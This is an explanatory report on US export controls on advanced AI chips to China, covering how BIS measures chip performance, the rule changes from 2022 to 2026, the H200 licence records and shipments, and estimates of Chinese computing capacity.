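# Export controls on advanced AI chips: the security case, the link to cyber operations, and the bills in Congress

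## What does it mean to control the export of an AI chip?

Export controls on advanced AI chips are US government rules that require companies to get permission before selling the most powerful AI processors to certain countries and buyers, above all in China. The Biden administration introduced them in October 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them, as it does export rules for other goods with both civilian and military uses. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS argued that China wanted the chips to build AI models that would help it overtake the American military. It wrote that the same models could improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction and surveillance systems.

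For some years both parties in Washington broadly supported restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales of chips well above the old limits, and members of Congress from both parties have since tried to take part of the decision away from the president.

### What the chips do

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor that does a huge number of simple calculations at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which the American company Nvidia first sold for computer games. In 2012 researchers at the University of Toronto used Nvidia's chips to create AlexNet, a program that taught itself to recognise the contents of photographs, and Nvidia then shifted its investment towards AI, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). An AI model is essentially a huge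 collection of numbers, called parameters or weights. Using the model means multiplying inputs by those numbers and adding up the results. GPUs suit this work because most of the multiplications can be done at the same time.

Developers need the chips to train AI models and to run them. During training, the computer processes enormous datasets and adjusts the model's weights until the model performs well. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question, write code or carry out a task.

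*Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Washington think tank IFP, explains that training is usually limited by the speed of a chip's arithmetic, while inference is usually limited by memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and processor. Inference has two stages. The chip first processes the user's whole request at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. It then generates the answer piece by piece, fetching the model's weights from memory again for each piece, so its arithmetic units are idle much of the time. A rule that measures only arithmetic speed will therefore describe a chip's value for training better than its value for inference.

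Export controls on advanced AI chips are feasible only because very few companies can make them, and Washington could do little about a product that dozens of countries made. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) describes how American firms design the chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them, and firms in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands build the factory equipment.

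### Licences and the Entity List

BIS draws its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The statute lets the agency keep a list of controlled items, forbid unauthorised exports of them and require a licence for each sale. It also covers re-exports, when a buyer in one foreign country ships the item to another, and transfers between users inside a foreign country. BIS also claims jurisdiction over many chips that never enter the United States, such as those shipped directly from Taiwan to Shanghai, if their makers used American technology or software to produce them.

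ECRA also frees BIS from the usual duty to publish a draft rule and take comments before acting. When companies complained that the October 2022 rule had come into force too quickly, BIS replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. The exemption also lets officials loosen a control as quickly as they tightened it.

A licence requirement still allows the exports that officials approve, so its effect depends on the policy they use to judge applications. Under a "presumption of denial", they refuse unless the applicant shows why its sale should be an exception. Under "case-by-case review", there is no default answer. The policy also affects how many companies apply, because few bother when they expect a refusal. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 chip and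 its equivalents to case-by-case review for China, and the agency estimated that the change would bring in 100 more applications a year.

To qualify for case-by-case review under the January 2026 rule, an exporter must certify, among other things, that the chips are not for a military user and that the sale will not delay orders from American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample of every shipment. If the exporter neither provides this certification nor commits to supply it before export, BIS reviews the application under a presumption of denial. Applicants must also attach a purchase order, and BIS will generally license no more chips than the order specifies, according to the regulations as they appeared in August 2026 on CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces customs rules.

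The controls described so far depend on what the item is and where it is going, but the Entity List adds restrictions based on who receives it. BIS uses the list to name companies, institutes and people that it believes are acting, or are at significant risk of acting, against the national security or foreign policy interests of the United States. Suppliers need a licence to send them items that they might otherwise ship freely. The Defense Department keeps a separate list of "Chinese Military Companies", which includes the internet company Tencent, but being on that list does not by itself create a BIS licence requirement.

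### How BIS measures a chip

To control "powerful" chips BIS needs a definition of power. It uses a number called total processing performance (TPP), which it introduced in the 2023 rule:

**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation**

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed, in trillions of multiply-and-add operations per second. The formula doubles it because the industry counts one multiplication plus one addition as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is in practice the speed printed on the manufacturer's datasheet. Bit length is the number of bits each number occupies in memory. A chip can usually do twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, with some loss of accuracy, and multiplying by the bit length cancels that advantage. For example, a chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits has a TPP of 4,800, the same as one that performs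 300 trillion at 16 bits.

If a chip's TPP varies with bit length, BIS counts the highest value. It calculates TPP from "dense" speeds, which exclude the gain some chips get from skipping zeros in the data.

A limit on TPP alone would be easy to get around: a designer could split one large chip into several small ones, each under the limit, and sell the customer more of them. BIS therefore also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the chip's logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. (Only dies made with modern, non-planar transistors count.) The control list entry for AI chips, number 3A090, combines the two measures. In the version that the Federal Register (2025) printed in January 2025, a data-centre chip falls into the upper tier if it has

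- a TPP of 4,800 or more, or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 5.92 or more.

It falls into a lower tier, where some sales can qualify for an exception from licensing, if it has

- a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

A hypothetical chip with a TPP of 4,000 would have a density of 10 on a 400-square-millimetre die, which would put it in the upper tier. On an 800-square-millimetre die, its density would be 5, which would put it in the lower tier. To stay off the list altogether, the chip would need more than 2,500 square millimetres of silicon, which would make it very expensive for its mediocre performance.

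Designers work close to these limits. Nvidia's H20, made for the Chinese market, performs 296 trillion operations a second at 8 bits, by IFP's figures. Its TPP is therefore 296 × 8 = 2,368, which is 32 short of the lower tier's 2,400. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia made the H20 by cutting down its GH100 die. That die measures 814 square millimetres, so the H20's density is about 2.9, below the 3.2 at which a chip with its TPP would be controlled.

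The H200 uses the same die at full strength. NVIDIA advertises 3,958 trillion operations a second at 8 bits, a figure that assumes zero-skipping. The dense speed is half that, 1,979, so the TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. NVIDIA's *DGX B200 Datasheet* (2026) lists a dense speed of 36,000 trillion operations a second at 8 bits for a server with eight B200 chips, which are from the later Blackwell generation. Each chip therefore does 4,500, and its TPP is 4,500 × 8 = 36,000. The calculation at 4 bits gives the same TPP, because the speed doubles and the bit length halves.

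| Chip | Dense speed at 8 bits (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | Outside entry 3A090: over the 1,600 line, but not dense enough to be caught at that speed |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3.3 times the 4,800 line; eligible for case-by-case review for China since January 2026 |
| B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | 7.5 times the 4,800 line; presumption of denial for China |

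The last column depends on a second pair of limits. The January 2026 rule offers case-by-case review for exports to China only to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200, with a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second, is below both limits, while the B200, with about 8,000, is above both. The H20 falls outside the entry, but the Trump administration still announced a ban on its sale to China in April 2025, then reversed the ban a few months later. BIS can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, whatever the published thresholds are.

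TPP is a serviceable measure, but it has known faults that matter for most of the later arguments about which chips to sell. One is that it ignores memory. When Nvidia prepared the H20 and two smaller chips for China in late 2023, the research firm SemiAnalysis found that one of the three was over 20 per cent faster at language-model inference than the H100, the flagship chip that China could no longer buy. The H100 has nearly seven times the TPP of the H20 and the same TPP as the H200. BIS has since partly corrected this fault with the bandwidth limit in the 2026 rule and a separate control on high-bandwidth memory sold on its own.

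Comparisons between generations are also unreliable. By NVIDIA's figures, the B300, successor to the B200, performs 13,500 trillion dense operations a second at 4 bits, for a TPP of 54,000. That is 18,000 more than the B200's, but at 8 bits the B300 is no faster. The higher score matters only if developers can work with 4-bit numbers, and industry experts told IFP in late 2025 that no developers were yet using them to speed up training in this way.

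The most serious limitation is that TPP measures a single chip, while AI developers use thousands together. A buyer who cannot get the best chip can buy more of the second best, at a higher total cost, so a threshold does little to cap a country's computing power unless it comes with a limit on quantity. Under the 2026 rule, the total TPP of a given product shipped to China may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to American customers.

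Regulators have had to replace a performance measure like this before. According to the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), an earlier formula for computers gave too much weight to systems built from cheap, widely available processors and failed to identify the specialised machines that worried the Pentagon.

### Who decides

Commerce issues the licence but shares the decision with the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. BIS sends them the applications, and officials who disagree can appeal to higher levels and ultimately to the president. The same departments sit with Commerce on the End-User Review Committee, which handles changes to the Entity List.

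The Constitution gives Congress the power to "regulate Commerce with foreign Nations". Congress has delegated part of that power to the executive through a series of statutes, including four comprehensive ones since 1949, by Khawam's count, and it can narrow or take back what it has delegated. The House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee handle most of Congress's work on export controls. The Banking Committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chip smuggling on 3 December 2026.

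A chip bill normally starts in one of these committees, whose members amend it and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. Many bills get no further. In the House, the majority party's leaders control which bills reach the floor. In the Senate, 60 of the 100 members must usually agree to end debate on a contested bill. Both chambers must then pass identical text, and if the president vetoes it, it becomes law only if two-thirds of each chamber votes to override. A lopsided committee vote is weak evidence that a bill will pass. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress review and block chip sales, cleared House Foreign Affairs by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026 but still had all the later steps ahead of it.

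That is why the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill, appeals to sponsors of export controls. Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades. A measure inside it does not need its own floor time, and a president can block that measure only by vetoing the whole bill. Congress has used the NDAA for export controls before. ECRA became law as part of the NDAA for fiscal year 2019. Twenty years earlier, amid concern about technology reaching China, Congress used the NDAA for fiscal year 1999 to move commercial satellites from the Commerce Department's control to the State Department's.

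A provision in the defence bill can pass one chamber and still not become law. The House and Senate usually pass different versions of the bill, and a small group of senior members then negotiates the final text, largely in private. The GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones, passed the Senate in 2025, but the negotiators left it out after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it.

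## How have US rules on chip sales changed since 2022?

After the GAIN AI Act was dropped from the defence bill, the executive branch continued to set the rules for chip sales alone. From October 2022 to January 2025 it mostly tightened them, partly because Nvidia kept designing chips that fell just under the limits. The Trump administration then withdrew one major rule, banned sales of the H20, then allowed them again, and later opened the way to sales of the far more powerful H200.

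### Two rules and the chips designed around them

On 7 October 2022 BIS began to require licences for sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, with a presumption of denial for most applicants. The same rule restricted sales of the equipment that Chinese factories would need to make such chips. It controlled a chip only if its processing score, calculated in nearly the same way as today's TPP, was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The rule considered data exchange because developers train large models by splitting the work across thousands of chips that constantly swap results, so slow connections slow down training.

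The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid it by selling chips that failed one of them. It reduced the connection speed of its two leading data-centre chips, the A100 and H100, to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the modified versions in China as the A800 and H800. The H800 still did AI arithmetic as fast as the H100, with a score more than three times the rule's limit for processing performance.

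BIS closed this gap in October 2023. It replaced the connection-speed test with limits based on TPP and performance density, which brought both chips under the controls. It also extended the licence requirement to more than 40 other countries, and to sales anywhere in the world to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Without the headquarters rule, a Chinese company could have bought the chips through a foreign subsidiary.

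Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20, which had fast memory, a feature the new measures did not cover. Both times, Nvidia reduced only the capabilities that the rule measured. The first redesign still left Chinese buyers with slower connections, and the second with much slower training.

### Quotas for most of the world

In its last days in office, the Biden administration also tried to control where chips went in the rest of the world. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, published in January 2025, sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy almost freely. China and other embargoed countries still faced a presumption of denial. Each of the others, including India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland, got a default quota of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, for the three years to the end of 2027.

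Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the framework. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework and told officials not to enforce it, arguing that it would burden American companies and offend friendly governments by giving them second-class status. So no exporter had to keep to the quotas. The 2022 and 2023 controls on China stayed in force.

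### From the H20 to the H200

By then the administration had tightened the controls on China. In April 2025 BIS told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell the H20 there, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. In July the administration changed its mind and said it would grant licences, and in August Trump said Nvidia would pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from the sales.

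Earlier administrations had insisted that national security controls were not negotiable. Khawam argues that the reversals turned chip restrictions into a flexible tool of trade policy. The next change supports that reading. In October 2025 Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in South Korea. He said afterwards that they had discussed China's chip purchases but not Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to ABC News. On 8 December, according to a law firm's note on JD Supra, he announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and AMD its equivalent, the MI325X, in exchange for a 25 per cent fee. The administration reasoned that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than on Chinese ones.

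### What the January 2026 rule requires

BIS turned the announcement into a rule five weeks later, with limits of 21,000 for TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second for memory bandwidth. It seems to have set both limits just above the MI325X's specifications. By AMD's published figures, that chip has a TPP of about 20,920 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second.

The offer of case-by-case review is narrower than it first appears. It applies only to chips exported from the United States to users in China or Macau. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), a law firm's summary, points out that shipments from other countries, and transfers within China, still face a presumption of denial. So do exports to Chinese companies' sites elsewhere. On paper, at least, Alibaba would find it easier to get a licence for H200s in Shanghai than for the same chips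 in Malaysia. (BIS issued a separate rule on Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres in November 2026.)

The exporter must certify that no American order will be late and that the chips will not take up factory capacity that would otherwise produce similar or better chips for users in the United States. It must also keep within the cap of 50 per cent of American sales. The cap counts everything shipped since the product went on sale, so Nvidia has a large allowance for the H200 because it had already sold many of them at home. Khawam puts the allowance at nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents, roughly double what Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. The allowance will grow only while American customers keep buying the H200 instead of newer chips.

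The cap also discourages the kind of redesign that produced the H800. It is set at half of a chip's American sales, so a chip made only for China would have a cap of zero. Nvidia could still design a chip slow enough to need no licence.

Other conditions concern the buyer. Under the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires the exporter to

- describe how the buyer screens its own customers and how it protects the site where it will keep the chips;
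- list any customers who will use the chips remotely from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or four other named places, or whose parent companies have headquarters there;
- confirm that no military or military-intelligence user will get remote access; and
- if the buyer rents out computing power, verify that neither it nor its customers will pass on the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone not named in the licence, unless BIS agrees.

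Read literally, the last condition would stop Alibaba, which runs a large cloud business, from using licensed H200s to train an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download. Alibaba has published many such models.

### The 25 per cent charge

The government collects its 25 per cent as a tariff, under a law that lets the president tax imports that threaten national security. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the tariff uses the same performance thresholds as the export rule.

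The United States can charge an import tariff on H200 chips bound for China because they must enter the country first. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and the shortest route to a Chinese customer would bypass the United States. But the rule favours only exports from American territory and requires the laboratory tests, whatever their security value, to take place there. The tariff is due when the chips arrive.

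Khawam mentions that critics have questioned whether the charge is legal. The Constitution forbids any tax or duty on goods exported from a state, and ECRA forbids BIS from charging a fee in connection with a licence application. The administration can reply that it is taxing an import, which the law allows. Critics can answer that the chips enter the US only to be re-exported, and that Trump announced the charge as the price of permission to sell to China. The critics' argument seems closer to how the scheme works, but a court might look only at its legal form. Nvidia and AMD have the clearest grounds to sue, but doing so would put their own licences at risk.

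### Can anyone check the promises?

Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, concluded that the certifications face "significant verification challenges". According to Khawam's summary, they argue that once the chips are in China, buyers can redirect them, and that the most likely buyers have documented relationships with the Chinese military. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US official, would ban AI chip sales to China altogether. He argues that no policy allowing such sales can work in practice, be enforceable and protect American security all at once.

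Some of the conditions are easy to check. A laboratory can measure a chip's speed, and Nvidia's sales records will show whether the company has stayed within the cap. The promise about factory capacity is harder to test, because it depends on what TSMC would have made instead. The conditions on the buyer matter most for security, and they are the hardest to enforce. American officials need Beijing's consent to inspect a data centre in China, and an exporter relies largely on the buyer to say who is using the chips. If a Chinese company published a new open-weight model, BIS might have no way to prove which chips had trained it.

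Commerce has defended the rule several times. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said in the bureau's announcement that export controls should change as technology does, and that controlled sales of the H200 would strengthen the American technology industry. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Congress in February 2026 that Nvidia "must live with" the detailed terms of its licences. Under the rule, BIS will "routinely confirm" relevant parts of the certifications by whatever methods it thinks appropriate, but the rule doesn't name any. These replies show that exporters have to promise a lot, but do little to answer Egan and Sanders's objection that nobody can verify the promises that matter.

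### The licence records

ECRA normally keeps licence applications confidential but allows disclosure when secrecy would harm the national interest. On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee used that exception, and its Republican chairman, Brian Mast, published records of Nvidia's and AMD's applications to sell chips to China. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) reports that the companies asked to sell 3.4 million chips and that BIS approved more than 879,000 between December 2025 and May 2026.

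Four of the approved buyers are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of Chinese military companies. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, lists approvals of 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for the search company Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, which add up to 272,000, or 31 per cent of the total approved. McGuire called it "astonishing" that such companies had received over 30 per cent of the chips sent to China, and doubted that Commerce had seriously reviewed the applications. His percentage is right for approvals, but the records do not show how many chips any company received.

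The approvals did not necessarily break any rule. The Pentagon's list does not bind BIS, and the Pentagon added some of the buyers only after BIS had approved their licences, according to Bloomberg Law reporting cited in Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Tencent's approval is still hard to explain, because Tencent was on the list before the January rule. An exporter has to certify that its chips are not for a "military end user", which BIS defines itself. By approving Tencent, the government accepted that a company the Pentagon links to the Chinese military was not a military end user under export law.

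Other details cast doubt on the quality of the review. The committee said that every application from Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of the chips being diverted to someone else as "low". Nvidia's applications named two companies, Maginfra and New Matrix, that Mast described as suspected smuggling fronts. Neither company replied to questions from CNBC. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said BIS seemed to approve licences with little scrutiny. Three days before the release, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, accused the department in a letter of weakening its safeguards (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Tells Lutnick*, 2026).

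BIS replied that several agencies take part in licensing decisions and that it had given Congress information about denials too. Nvidia said the process had taken more than half a year and had led to strict conditions and limited volumes. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, thought officials had shown some restraint, since they had approved only about one chip in four.

That ratio is weaker evidence of careful review than it looks. The records may include applications that BIS had not yet decided, and exporters may have asked for far more chips than the cap allowed. The approved total is also close to Khawam's estimate that the cap would permit at most 900,000 H200s. This could be a coincidence, because the total includes AMD's chips as well as Nvidia's. But the cap may have limited the total more than any judgement about the buyers did.

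### Few of the approved chips have arrived

The records listed the shipments as "approved, not shipped" as of 11 May 2026. Reuters reported that month that Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200 but that none had received any. In July Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that shipments had begun but that there had been "very few". *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) also described deliveries as negligible, even as more buyers obtained licences.

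Larger shipments followed in the summer. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). By November, Reuters was reporting similar quantities for several major internet companies.

Nvidia reported selling $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products, the family that includes the H200, to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At an assumed price of $25,000 per chip, that would be about 96,000 chips, or about a ninth of the number BIS had approved. The sales made up about 2 per cent of Nvidia's $115.8 billion revenue that quarter.

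Two unnamed people told Reuters in early November that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to let them into mainland China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). BIS treats Hong Kong as part of China, so an American licence can cover a delivery there. The reported stockpile is hard to reconcile with sales of $2.4 billion, which would mean Nvidia charged only $4,000 per chip, far too little for an H200. Nvidia may not yet have counted most of the chips as sales, or the sources may have overstated the stockpile. Either way, the report suggests that by then Beijing's approval was the main obstacle.

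### Why Beijing has limited purchases

Beijing began to discourage purchases before the H200 was on offer. When Washington allowed the H20 again in July 2025, Chinese authorities cited security concerns and told companies not to buy it. After Trump's December announcement, the authorities held emergency meetings and told the big technology companies to pause their H200 orders. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said China was "rejecting" the chip (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). Beijing later gave some companies conditional approval, reportedly on the understanding that they would also buy Chinese chips.

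China relaxed its limits slightly in July 2026. Officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI developer DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s if they stated how many they wanted and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The total might be below 200,000, less than a quarter of what BIS had approved. By August China was issuing import licences case by case, much as Washington was doing for exports. Each company had to keep most of its American allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). That would help explain a stockpile in Hong Kong.

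McGuire argued early in 2026 that the refusals were almost certainly a negotiating tactic, because Chinese AI companies badly needed the chips. AJ Kourabi of SemiAnalysis thought Beijing was trying to build up its own chip industry while getting the best foreign chips it could. Wei Shaojun, vice-chairman of China's semiconductor industry association, similarly said that China would import chips to help it catch up while continuing to develop its own.

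Later events fit Kourabi's view better. Beijing kept its limits for months after BIS approved the sales. By then it had little left to gain by bargaining over the H200, although it may still have hoped for Blackwell chips. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) saw the July decision as temporary relief for companies short of training chips, with self-sufficiency still the goal. Allowing only limited H200 imports suggests that Beijing wanted both to protect its chipmakers and to help its AI companies.

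On 17 November 2026, two days before Mast released the records, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. She did not say why, or whether the halt was permanent.

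## What is the case for restricting sales, and have the restrictions slowed Chinese AI?

Few H200s have reached Chinese data centres, so Chinese developers still largely face the chip shortage that the older limits were meant to create. The controls have probably made that shortage worse, but it is much harder to say how much they have held back Chinese models, which seemed to have almost caught up in July 2026 and had fallen behind again by December.

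The main argument for restricting sales goes like this:

1. Advanced AI will give a country's armed forces and intelligence services a large advantage.
2. Building advanced AI, and running it on a large scale, takes an enormous amount of compute, meaning computing capacity.
3. China cannot make enough good chips to supply that compute itself.
4. So if the United States and its allies refuse to sell the chips, they will keep a lead that they might otherwise lose.

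Chips matter here only as a means to AI. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, criticizes analysts of the controls for following every development in semiconductors and losing sight of this. Khawam reports that Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, has called China's shortage of advanced chips "the central bottleneck" keeping it from overtaking the United States in AI. The case for restricting sales also assumes, without saying so, that China cannot get most of what it needs by smuggling chips or renting them abroad.

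The claim about military advantage is plausible but mostly a forecast. In 2023, BIS described how future models might improve weapons and military planning. By December 2026 there was a more concrete example, as the National Security Agency and several large technology companies had urged organisations to upgrade their encryption because advances in AI had put current systems at risk. *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) connects this warning to the debate over chips. A government that could read its rivals' encrypted messages would have an intelligence advantage. But armed forces also have to fit AI into their equipment, planning and training, and the country with the best models will not necessarily do this best.

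Some supporters go further, including Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, who has compared selling the chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Unlike nuclear weapons, AI chips are used mostly for civilian work. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the debate because it competes with the Chinese companies that want the chips, as does Nvidia, which opposes the restrictions and profits from selling the chips.

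### Would the Chinese military use the chips?

A narrower argument is that the Chinese military might use American chips directly. McGuire expects this to happen under the January 2026 rule, whatever exporters certify. The public evidence, such as the Pentagon's listing of Tencent, is mostly about the buyers' ties to the military. Those ties are a good reason to distrust a buyer's promises, but they do not show how any particular chip has been used.

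The trouble with this argument is that an army can do a lot with a small share of a country's chips. In a transcript leaked in July 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that the company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that this many chips could plausibly serve all of DeepSeek's current users. The research group Epoch AI (2026) expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, so 16,000 is about four days' production. Beijing could presumably reserve that many for its armed forces, which could then run open-weight models on them without needing permission, and American export policy can do little to prevent this.

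Chips are also largely interchangeable. If Alibaba uses an H200 to run a shopping assistant, it needs fewer Huawei chips, leaving more for other buyers. Conditions on the end user would therefore achieve little even if every buyer kept its word. For the same reason, the broader argument is stronger, because it concerns the total amount of compute in China, regardless of who owns it.

### How much compute does China have?

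Analysts usually count compute in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's speed by that of Nvidia's H100. By this measure, an H200 counts as one and an H20 as 0.15.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in spring 2026, adds up every route by which Chinese companies get compute:

| Route | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
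| Smuggled into China | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Used remotely in other countries | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The figures for smuggling and remote use come from simulations that rest on many guesses. News of a single smuggling case raised the smuggling estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000. A colleague working independently also arrived at about 2.8 million by estimating how much compute China's models would need, which is some reassurance.

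That would be about 14 per cent of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the total at the end of 2025, less than any one of the biggest American cloud companies, and that their share had been falling. The two estimates differ mostly in what they count. Epoch AI includes only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips bought by customers in mainland China. ChinaTalk's numbers for the same categories come to about 6 per cent, but this is weak confirmation because ChinaTalk took many of them from Epoch AI.

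Chinese compute is also split among many developers. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of strong Chinese developers against three American leaders. The failure of any one developer would therefore do the industry little harm, but each developer gets fewer chips. *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, quotes a think-tank estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic will each control the equivalent of 1.8 million Nvidia B300s by the end of 2026. That is five times as much as ByteDance's main AI team and more than 36 times as much as DeepSeek.

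Individual sites show a similar gap. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite photographs to study a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia that is among the largest AI data centres in China. They measured the rooftop cooling equipment to calculate how much heat it could remove, and from that estimated how much power the computers inside could draw. Four buildings had enough cooling for dense racks of AI chips, 286 megawatts in all, and three of them were running. From Huawei's sales when each building opened, they inferred that the campus was using about 113,000 Ascend chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s.

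This is about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. The estimate ranges widely, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, but even the highest figure would be only about 12 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity. Cottier and Bye found just two other Chinese sites likely to match Horinger or slightly exceed it. The size of a single site matters more for training than for inference, which a company can divide among many smaller sites. China has plenty of electricity for data centres, and *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) suggests that this could help it narrow the gap, although Horinger's weak point is its chips.

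### Can China make enough chips?

Huawei is the largest Chinese maker of AI chips, with about three-quarters of domestic supply by ChinaTalk's figures. Its best chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, does 8-bit arithmetic about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's B300 does 4-bit arithmetic nearly seven times as fast as the Ascend 950.

Huawei also makes fewer chips than Nvidia. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million in 2026, about four times as many as Huawei. Accounting for speed as well, it estimates that Huawei's output that year will be equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei would add less than 4 per cent as much compute.

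The immediate obstacle is high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before an American ban took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects them to use up the stockpile in 2026. Chinese factories make too little to replace it. Of the 1.5 million chips Huawei will make in 2026, only about 240,000 will have Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and half will use a slower kind. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028.

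SMIC, the Chinese company that makes the processors, cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, and it fits about half as many transistors into each square millimetre as TSMC does. So China's weakness in chipmaking is partly a result of other export controls, on memory and factory equipment. If the case for restricting chip sales rests on that weakness, it also depends on those controls holding.

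Epoch AI also tested an optimistic case, in which China greatly expands its memory production by 2030. Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. Huawei announced a faster schedule for its new chips in September 2026, but Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, still thought Huawei was unlikely to catch up.

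Comparing Nvidia with Huawei is only a rough way to compare two countries, but the corrections are small beside a gap of 25 to one. Nvidia sells to the whole world, and Huawei has Chinese competitors. One competitor, Iluvatar CoreX, reported that its newest chip beat the H200 on some measures, according to DIGITIMES's *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power* (2026). But Iluvatar had delivered only about 50,000 chips by the middle of 2025, and making one good chip is little evidence that a company can make a million. Comparing output by arithmetic speed also undervalues Huawei's chips for inference. Measured by memory bandwidth, Huawei's output using Chinese memory would be about 3 per cent of Nvidia's in 2028 instead of 1 per cent.

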